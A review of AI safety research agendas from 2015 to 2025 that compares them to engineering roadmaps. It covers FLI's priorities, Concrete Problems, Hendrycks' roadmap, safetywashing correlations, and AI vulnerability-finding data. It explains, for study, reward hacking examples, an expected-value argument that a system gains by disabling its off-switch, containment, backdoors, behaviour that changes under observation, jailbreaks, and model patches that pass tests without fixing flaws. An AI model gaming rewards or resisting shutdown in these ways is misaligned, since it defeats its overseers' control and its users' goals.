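# AI safety research roadmaps and consensus agendas, 2015 to 2025

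## What a research roadmap is, and the priorities published in 2015

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, whether through design flaws, misuse, or behaviour that nobody foresaw. Most AI research aims instead to make systems more capable. Lowering a speech recogniser's error rate is capability work, while studying what a self-driving car will do on an unfamiliar road, or whether a passenger can take the wheel in time, is safety work. The two overlap, since a car that copes with unfamiliar roads is both safer and more capable, but funders still have to decide which projects count as safety research.

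Since 2015, groups of researchers have published lists of the AI safety problems they think need work. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is an early list covering computer science, law and economics. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors published a roadmap for machine learning. In 2024, Usman Anwar and co-authors published an agenda for large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. The Singapore Consensus came out in 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026. People use the word "roadmap" fairly loosely for such documents, although engineers use it more strictly.

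### What engineers mean by a roadmap

A technology roadmap is a shared plan that sets dated, measurable targets for a technology and lists the problems that must be solved to reach each one. A research agenda lists problems its authors think are worth working on and explains why, but it need not include dates. A consensus document is an agenda that many contributors have revised until it states what they broadly agree on.

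The semiconductor industry's roadmaps are a clear example of the strict kind. Its American trade association published national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first international version came out in 1999. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition* (2009), or ITRS, covers the 15 years to 2024. Its core is a set of tables with one column per year. One row gives the half-pitch of flash memory, which is half the distance from one line of the circuit pattern to the next and measures how finely manufacturers can print a chip. The values fall from 38 nanometres in 2009 to 20 in 2014, 10 in 2020 and 6.3 in 2024.

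The numbers are also colour-coded. White means that manufacturers already have a solution and are refining it, and yellow means that they know of one but still have to develop it. A separate mark means that a stopgap will do for the start of production. Red means that no solution is known, and the industry calls the red region the "Red Brick Wall". The editors insist that red numbers are warnings rather than targets. They expect research to turn some red numbers yellow, perhaps late, and expect the industry never to reach others.

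The date in each column is also defined exactly. The "year of production" is reached when one company has brought a technology into production and a second has followed, typically within three months. Production includes customers' approval to ship. This definition lets outsiders check later whether the industry hit a target. Sixteen working groups write the chapters, so someone is responsible for keeping each table up to date. No company promises to meet the numbers, and ITRS warns against using them in legal disputes. Companies still used the roadmap to measure themselves against one another, which made it to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy.

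This example yields five features by which to judge a document about AI safety:

- Scope: which problems fall inside it, and which outside?
- Order of priority: do the authors rank the problems, and on what grounds?
- Dated targets: what do they want researchers to have achieved, and by when?
- Tests of completion: how would anyone tell that a problem is solved?
- Named owners: who is responsible for each part?

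A safety agenda may lack some of these for good reasons. The chip makers were extending a trend with four decades of data behind it. They could also measure half-pitch in nanometres, while nobody has a unit for how well a machine does what people want.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The 2015 paper grew out of a meeting held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January that year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, brought together about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. So that people would speak candidly, the organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). According to FLI's *2015 a year in review*, few AI researchers had been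 thinking about safety before the meeting, and essentially everyone there had signed an open letter by its end. This is the organiser's own account, but the list of signatories supports at least the claim about the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", not just more capable. It explains the phrase to mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." More than 8,000 people signed, including the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

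The letter's eight thousand signatories agreed that such research is timely and that there are concrete things to work on. An attached paper listed them. In a draft of that paper dated 23 January 2015, under the same title as the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input and thank 17 other people by name for comments. *AI Magazine* published the finished article that December. The signatories did not negotiate the paper's contents, so it is a very widely endorsed research agenda but not a consensus document.

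### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues divide research priorities into short-term and long-term. The short-term priorities have three parts, and the first two are economics and law and ethics. On economics, they ask which jobs will be automated and in what order, what policies could help displaced workers, and whether measures such as GDP per head still capture welfare in a heavily automated economy. On law and ethics, they discuss privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. They note that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits.

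The computer science part has had the longest life, because of a four-part scheme that the Singapore Consensus took up again ten years later. Each heading corresponds to a way in which a system can fail, and three of them come with a question an engineer might ask:

| Heading | The problem | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" |
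| Validity | Making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties | (none) |
| Control | Keeping meaningful human control once the system is running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

Verification was the most mature of these in 2015. Programmers had already built seL4, the core of an operating system, and checked it mathematically against a formal specification, a precise statement of how it should behave. Russell and colleagues hoped to extend such proofs to AI by building agents from separate modules, proving something about each one, and combining the guarantees. They acknowledged that this would be difficult, because an ordinary program runs on a machine whose workings the programmer knows completely, while a robot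 acts in a world its designer knows only in part. If the robot also learns, the available guarantees become statistical: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learned system is at most ε. Most such results assumed simplified conditions, such as training examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and even then required impractically large amounts of data.

If researchers overcome these obstacles, the theorem they prove will have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The agent can still turn out badly in two ways.

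One is that the assumption φ is false. For example, a proof might show that a robot vacuum cleaner will never fall over if the floor is level. In a house with stairs, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fall.

The other is that the robot satisfies ψ and people dislike the result. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which designers ask a robot vacuum to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot collects 100 grams in one pass. If it then empties the container onto the carpet and starts over, its total rises to 200 grams, and it can keep adding 100 grams this way without limit. This behaviour satisfies the requirement because the requirement measures dirt collected, but the owner wants a clean floor.

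The two failures can also combine. For example, a robot's requirement ψ might be "pick up everything lying on the floor", and its assumption φ might be "there is only dirt on the floor". The requirement is sensible if φ is true. But if someone drops an earring, φ is false, and the robot does damage by satisfying ψ.

A better specification ψ would fix the vacuum cleaner's behavior. But no proof can show that a given ψ is good enough, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against. Russell and colleagues note that software engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. Validity therefore needs its own heading, and progress on verification alone cannot ensure safety.

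Security and control get briefer treatment. AI systems in critical roles give attackers more targets. Verified software would remove many of the bugs they exploit, though again only as far as the assumptions behind the verification hold. The discussion of control mainly concerns vehicles and weapons, and its test case is the moment when an automated car returns control to a person.

### The long-term problems

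The long-term half uses the same four headings for systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks.

The distinctive problem in verification is a system that rewrites itself. An agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe might consider replacing itself with a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To approve the change, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It therefore has to show that the proof system they share is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is harmless. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove this within the shared system. Russell and colleagues left open whether this obstacle can be avoided.

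Others doubted that proof was the right tool. In a project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, researchers at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA objected that such proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world and so establish very little. They proposed systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep a change only if experience supports it. This avoids the problem posed by Gödel's theorem, but the system discovers that a modification is bad only after making it.

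In the long term, validity becomes the problem of giving a powerful system the right goals, which the paper calls "aligning" its values with ours. Writing the goals down looked hopeless, since even translating the law literally into a formal goal was far beyond anyone's ability. A literal translation would also have worked badly, because legislators write laws for human readers who already share their background values. Russell and colleagues suggest that a system might learn values instead, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system uses a reward signal to work out how to behave, whereas the inverse method uses a person's behaviour to work out what they are trying to achieve.

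The weak point is the assumption that people act rationally, or almost rationally, on their preferences. A student who puts off an essay until midnight may not prefer to write then. Owain Evans won a grant to work on this problem. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists procrastination, addiction and impulsive choice as behaviour from which existing algorithms would draw false conclusions.

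In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward signal is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to take control of the signal than to do the intended task. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the same problem one of its main topics.

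In its section on security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes research on "containers", closed environments for systems that might behave badly outside, in case validity and control both remain unsolved. A container guards against the system inside it, whereas security work usually guards against outside attackers. If a container that can hold any system is too difficult to build, engineers could design a specific system and its container together, taking the weaknesses of each into account when designing the other.

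The control problem is about shutdown. Suppose completing a task is worth V to a system, and there is a probability q that its operators will switch it off first. The system's expected value is (1 − q)V if it leaves the switch alone, and V minus any loss from tampering if it disables the switch. It therefore does better by tampering whenever that loss is less than qV, even if it has no wish to survive. Similar reasoning favours gathering resources, since they help with nearly any task. Researchers call systems without these tendencies "corrigible". Russell and colleagues thought it might be possible to design goals that give a system no reason to avoid shutdown, but a system rewarded too much for being switched off would have a reason to bring that about.

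The paper does well on scope but has little of the other four features. It divides problems into short-term and long-term according to when they become relevant, but does not rank them within either group. It describes its lists as examples, "by no means" exhaustive. It sets no target dates and names no owners. Except in verification, where a finished proof would be enough, it gives no way to tell when a problem is solved. Most of the long-term problems would be marked red in the semiconductor tables, although red cells there still include a number and a year.

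### Is it like home insurance?

Russell and colleagues argue that such problems were worth working on in 2015, even though systems of this kind did not exist. They say few people would confidently call the chance of building them negligible, given the track record of such predictions. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They argue that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify the research, just as a non-negligible chance of fire justifies spending a modest amount on home insurance.

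The comparison leaves out some steps. Let s be the probability that broadly human-level AI arrives, h the probability that it then causes some great loss L, and r the share of that risk that the research would remove. Spending an amount c is worthwhile if s × h × r × L is greater than c. Rutherford's mistake is relevant only to s. A homeowner also knows roughly what r is, because the insurer has signed a contract to pay, but research comes with no such contract. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, explaining its contribution to FLI's grants in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), said the most significant risk was that the work might not turn out to be useful.

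The argument still holds under pessimistic assumptions if the spending is small. If s and h are each 10 percent and the research removes a thousandth of the risk, then spending $6.5 million, the amount FLI eventually awarded, breaks even when the catastrophe would cause a loss of $650 billion, less than 4 percent of American output in 2015. Anyone who thinks a larger catastrophe is a serious possibility should therefore accept a modest investment.

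The argument is no help in choosing between problems, since it supports equally anything with a small chance of helping. It also doesn't settle when to do the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another grant winner, pointed out in a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute that the eventual systems would probably have a different architecture from those of the day, and that research on distant problems can wait until more people join in. His caution about architecture was justified, because the large neural networks that came to dominate the field do not divide neatly into the modules that Russell and colleagues hoped to verify one at a time.

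Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI". "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" vigorously rejects this in its conclusion, arguing that AI's growing capabilities increase its effect on society and that AI researchers have a duty to make that effect a good one. This is a convincing answer about motives, especially since the heads of several leading AI laboratories signed the letter. It is a weaker answer to critics who worry about consequences, for example that talk of danger will lead to clumsy regulation. Open Philanthropy acknowledged some risk of that but judged that supporting serious research would on balance reduce it.

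### The grants

Musk pledged $10 million after the conference, and FLI used the money for what it describes as the first peer-reviewed grant programme in AI safety. The call for proposals repeated the paper's four headings almost word for word. It excluded work on "the standard goal of making AI more capable" and gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI expected to spend very roughly half of the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics combined, and 15 percent on education.

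The Future of Life Institute (FLI) selected 37 teams for grants from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to award about $7 million, according to the announcement of 1 July 2015 reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). FLI's grant database later listed the total as $6.5 million. Musk's funding for the round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

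The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge, and roughly matched the fifth of the funds that FLI had set aside for policy. Three projects dealt with learning human preferences from behaviour. Others worked on formal proofs for the software that updates an AI system's beliefs, systems that explain their decisions, legal liability, and human control of weapons. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, received a grant for systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate and ask a person for help. Four conference and education grants totalled about $449,000, less than half the expected share for education. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had led some strong teams to withdraw.

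A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy tried to assess what the grants had achieved. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Russell had also helped to get language similar to FLI's into a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 paper and by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, but he held that view with low confidence. Progress towards solving the listed problems was harder to judge, and the agenda included no measure of it. Open Philanthropy came away more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it.

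## From concrete problems to rated priorities, 2016 to 2021

The 2015 paper covered broad themes such as validity and control, and its long-term half concerned systems that nobody could yet build. Researchers who trained neural networks needed smaller problems that they could study on the systems they already had.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five research problems as "ready for experimentation today". It covers only accidents, meaning harm that the designer did not intend, and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects). If its reward depends on finding no mess, it might switch off its own cameras (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object on the floor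 (scalable oversight). While it experiments with ways of mopping, it must never push a wet mop into a socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those in training). Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the objective is right but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can do harm even under the right objective, because the system has learned from too little data or from the wrong data.

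*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of tiny test worlds for experiments, one of which turns side effects into a box-pushing puzzle. The agent earns reward only for reaching its goal. A separate performance score also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where it can't push the box out again. The difference between the reward and the performance score measures the side effect. The practical guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also organizes its section on AI safety around the same five concrete problems.

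### The case for starting early

The next roadmap was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The roadmap places itself alongside Jessica Taylor and co-authors' technical agenda of 2016, Jan Leike and co-authors' 2018 proposals on modelling rewards, and Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 discussion of safety when there are several stakeholders. It concentrates on problems in machine learning (ML) that greater capability can be expected to worsen, or that will otherwise get harder within the decade.

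They argue against waiting, partly because design choices become hard to change. By one estimate, about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. The internet's designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and engineers have been patching it for decades. Flaws in safety methods also take time to find, as they sometimes do in mathematical proofs. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the mistake.

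Another reason is that engineers cannot simply borrow the safety methods of ordinary software. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line in a conventional program, but a neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on huge numbers of numerical weights. Testing the network shows only how it handled the cases tested.

The remaining reason is competition. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators tend to write strict rules only after a disaster like this.

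The 75 percent figure is weak evidence about AI because it comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft. An aircraft design is hard to change once production begins, while AI developers replace their models every few months. But rapid replacement strengthens the point about testing, because it leaves less time to find the flaws in any one method.

### Four areas and twelve problems

Robustness means withstanding hazards, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. Rare cases are hard to handle. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a stop sign on a T-shirt, on an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Most research on attacks had assumed that an attacker could change an image only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues propose studying attacks that people can notice and that defenders have never seen, since malware only has to get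 past the detector and need not resemble harmless software.

Monitoring covers three problems. Anomaly detection means noticing unusual events or uses and warning an operator. Representative outputs are answers whose content and stated confidence reflect what the model has learned. Hidden functionality includes backdoors an attacker has planted, dangerous abilities the developers have not discovered, and covert behaviour such as acting differently under observation. One proposed experiment is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether detection tools find it.

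Alignment has five:

- Value learning: representing goals such as wellbeing that are hard to define and measure.
- Translating values into action: behaving well, as opposed to only knowing what good behaviour is.
- Proxy gaming: exploiting a measure that stands in for the real goal.
- Value clarification: revising objectives as people work through new ethical questions.
- Unintended consequences: harm that neither the people who set the objective nor the system pursuing it aimed at.

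In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attacking a learned reward function with another network, which would search for actions that score well but that people would reject. Researchers could then find the loopholes before the system does.

Systemic safety, the fourth area, concerns the setting in which people use AI. An AI system can behave as intended and still do harm if someone breaks into the computer it runs on, or if its owners make a rash decision in a crisis. The area's two problems are ML for cybersecurity and ML for better-informed decisions. The main proposal on cybersecurity is to build models that find and repair flaws in code.

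Systemic safety was the largest addition since 2016. The roadmap also covers deliberate attackers, whereas Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents. It includes abilities that emerge as models grow, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 learned without being explicitly taught. Reward hacking reappears as proxy gaming, but safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses both papers, drawing on the 2016 list to describe accidents and citing Hendrycks for the point that ordinary software safety methods are not enough.

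### Risk as a product

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues try to assess the value of each problem. They mark the 12 problems against four kinds of risk: to individual systems, to the organisations operating them, to society's institutions, and to all of these in the future. Every problem has a mark for future risk, so that column doesn't help anyone choose between them. They also mark the problems against five hazards: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, rare extremes, and adversaries and deception. Only anomaly detection is marked for all five.

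They then define risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × its harmful effect

Their example is a wet floor. Suppose it is wet for two hours a day, 50 people an hour cross it, and one wet crossing in 1,000 causes an injury. That makes 2 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.1 injuries a day, or one every ten days.

| Area | Measure | Hours wet | People per hour | Injuries per crossing | Injuries per day |
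|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | A mop that leaves less water | 1 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Systemic safety | A fan that dries the floor | 1 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Monitoring | A warning sign | 2 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Robustness | Younger, sturdier walkers | 2 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| All four | All four measures | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

The fan, the sign and the walkers come from the roadmap. The numbers are invented, and the mop is added here because the original example has no counterpart for alignment. Alignment and systemic safety both reduce the prevalence of hazards, alignment by making the AI system itself less hazardous and systemic safety by removing hazards around it. Together, the four measures cut injuries by a factor of 40, to one every 400 days, although no single measure cuts them by more than a factor of five.

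This calculation assumes that the measures don't interfere with one another, but they might. For example, people who rely on the sign may stop looking at the floor. The assumption is even worse with a deliberate attacker, who looks for the place where the sign is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no numerical values for the factors for any AI system. The formula is a good reason to work in all four areas, but it doesn't determine how much work each deserves.

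### Rating the problems

For that, they rate each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability:

| Rating | Importance: what progress would reduce | Neglectedness: how much research exists | Tractability: what effort would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risks of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Large efforts are unlikely to be highly fruitful yet |
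| 2 | Directly, risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention, or plenty for neighbouring problems | Reliable, continual progress |
| 3 | Directly, risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few related papers at leading conferences | A large effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains |

In that order, anomaly detection scores 3, 2 and 3; ML for cybersecurity 2, 3 and 3; and adversarial robustness 2, 1 and 2. Adding the ratings gives 8, 8 and 5, and multiplying them gives 18, 18 and 4. This arithmetic is only an illustration added here; Hendrycks and colleagues neither add nor multiply the ratings. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Suppose the three levels of importance were worth 1, 10 and 100, and those on the other two scales 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying would then break the tie, giving anomaly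 detection 800 and cybersecurity 160.

Anomaly detection rates higher than adversarial robustness on all three scales. Cybersecurity rates higher on two and ties on importance. Anyone who accepts the ratings should therefore assign the next researcher to anomaly detection or cybersecurity, unless that researcher is unusually good at adversarial robustness.

The advice applies only to the next researcher, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded if the whole community followed the table. They add that a popular topic can contain neglected parts, such as defence against unforeseen attacks, and that newcomers may do better on well-developed problems than on ones that still lack basic concepts.

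The 2021 paper improves on the 2015 paper in one feature of an engineering roadmap, since it gives an order of priority and the reasons for it. It still has no dated targets or named owners. It includes some measures, such as judging warnings of cyberattacks by how early and accurate they are, but no value at which a problem would count as solved.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cybersecurity's top rating for tractability is a prediction that later events can test. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues saw very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity and hoped that future systems would "not only flag security vulnerabilities but also fix them".

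Language models have become much better at flagging vulnerabilities. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Nicholas Carlini, one of the roadmap's four authors, worked with Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) on *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, which used Claude to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed 14 of them as high-severity.

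Fixing has been much slower. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to search important software for flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
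| Flaws for which maintainers had released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported. Of those reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms, so 12 percent is not the share of confirmed flaws that were patched. A released patch also protects only those who install it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6 percent, as of 22 May. The patched share thus doubled in under six months, but the number of unpatched reports nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

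The security firm VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, up from 202 in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that the 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw with a patch. The larger number is the better measure of patching. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that VulnCheck's post ends with an advertisement.

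VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity, and still had nine to assess. The outside firms confirmed a far higher share, 94.2 percent, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Their figure also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix.

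In May, Anthropic identified the bottleneck as the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws. Models might eventually relieve it by writing the patches, a hope expressed in the roadmap. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* in 2026, using two leading models and six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else, and few patches met that standard. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, much like the proxy gaming that the roadmap lists under alignment. The study covered only six difficult flaws, so it is weak evidence about routine repairs.

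The warning about crowding also looks apt. VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the time maintainers have to deal with a flaw before publication will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic is shortening the deadlines, even for maintainers who are already behind, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

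Attackers benefit from some of the same tools. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report, cites Google's security analysts, who say monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts think attackers may be using AI to study published patches and attack people who haven't installed them. So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic.

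In the risk product, finding a flaw reduces prevalence only once users have installed the fix, and publishing the flaw may increase exposure until then. The roadmap's rating was right about finding flaws, but it covered finding and fixing together, so it did not indicate that fixing would fall behind. A target for the median time from report to installed patch would have shown the delay.

### Safety scores and general capability

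The rise in CyberGym scores may owe little to safety research, since models that are better at programming in general should also be better at finding bugs. The same doubt applies to any safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, with Hendrycks as last author, measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

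They took 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. They entered each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a table B, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they found the weights w for which the weighted sum of a model's results varies most from model to model. Model i's capability score is that sum:

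capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

This single number captures 70.8 percent of the variation among chat models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 100 percent if safety and capability rank the models in the same order and −100 percent if they rank them in opposite orders. Higher scores always mean safer. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything under 40 percent low. Some results for chat models, sorted by the roadmap's areas, are:

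| Area | Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ANLI | Solving language problems chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Monitoring | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Monitoring | WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
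| Alignment | MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Alignment | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Alignment | Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely track capability. Whether a benchmark does so can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. For example, a model that is right on 90 percent of questions and always states 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is a weaker model that is right on 60 percent and always states 60 percent. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker one, and lower is better. Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for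 a measure that leaves accuracy out.

These results only partly support the 2021 roadmap. Hendrycks and colleagues had cited evidence that larger models repeat more misconceptions, but by 2024 more capable models were doing better on TruthfulQA. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, however, increased with capability. The roadmap aimed to focus on problems that greater capability would not solve, but none of its three ratings measures whether a problem fits that description.

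Developers who can afford larger models can also afford more safety training, so a high correlation between capability and a benchmark score doesn't prove that capability alone raised the score. But TruthfulQA results still correlate with capability at 69.7 percent among base models, which lack that later training. A test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good.

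Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This would give funders some protection against capability research relabelled as safety research, which had worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 grants. But this check only works where a benchmark exists. The study leaves out backdoors and anomaly detection because neither had well-established benchmarks, although the roadmap had given anomaly detection top ratings for importance and tractability three years earlier.

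## The 2024 agenda for large language models

The models in Ren and colleagues' study were all large language models (LLMs), which the 2021 roadmap had treated as one kind of machine learning among many. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues argued that LLMs needed their own agenda. Earlier lists, including those of 2016 and 2021, left out many problems specific to LLMs. The one earlier list that dealt only with LLMs covered little beyond accidents caused by badly specified objectives.

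In-context learning is an example of what was missing. An LLM can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Developers testing a model before release therefore can't foresee everything users will teach it afterwards, and some of it may bypass the model's safeguards.

The agenda has 42 authors, of whom 14 made major contributions and 16, including Yoshua Bengio, acted as advisers. Most of the 42 worked at universities. None listed a leading AI developer as an employer, whereas the 2021 roadmap had authors at Google and OpenAI. The agenda appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2024, and the Singapore Consensus later drew on it.

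### What counts as a foundational challenge

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of LLMs would be very difficult without overcoming it. They prioritized challenges that are not speculative, are ready for research, and matter for the risks of current or forthcoming models. The 2015 problem of an agent that must prove its own successor safe would probably not have met these criteria.

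The agenda's definitions are narrower than everyday usage. An LLM is aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, even if its users want something else. It is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as testing its behaviour or explaining how it works.

An aligned system can still be unsafe. Suppose a company builds a model to summarise patients' notes faithfully. The model is aligned with that aim, but it doesn't recognise the name of a rare drug and leaves out an allergy, so a patient may die. The developer's intentions can also make an aligned system unsafe. If a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its app, an aligned chatbot may keep lonely users awake all night.

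This definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, but the agenda discusses attackers and malicious users at length.

### Eighteen challenges

Anwar and colleagues sort the challenges into three categories. In the table, pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows.

| Category | Challenge | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
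| Scientific understanding | In-context learning | Nobody fully understands how models learn from a prompt |
| | Capabilities | A low score may mean that a model can't do a task or that it won't |
| | Scale | The abilities of larger models are hard to predict |
| | Reasoning | It is unclear how reasoning arises and where its limits lie |
| | Agents | Models that act on their own may take harmful shortcuts |
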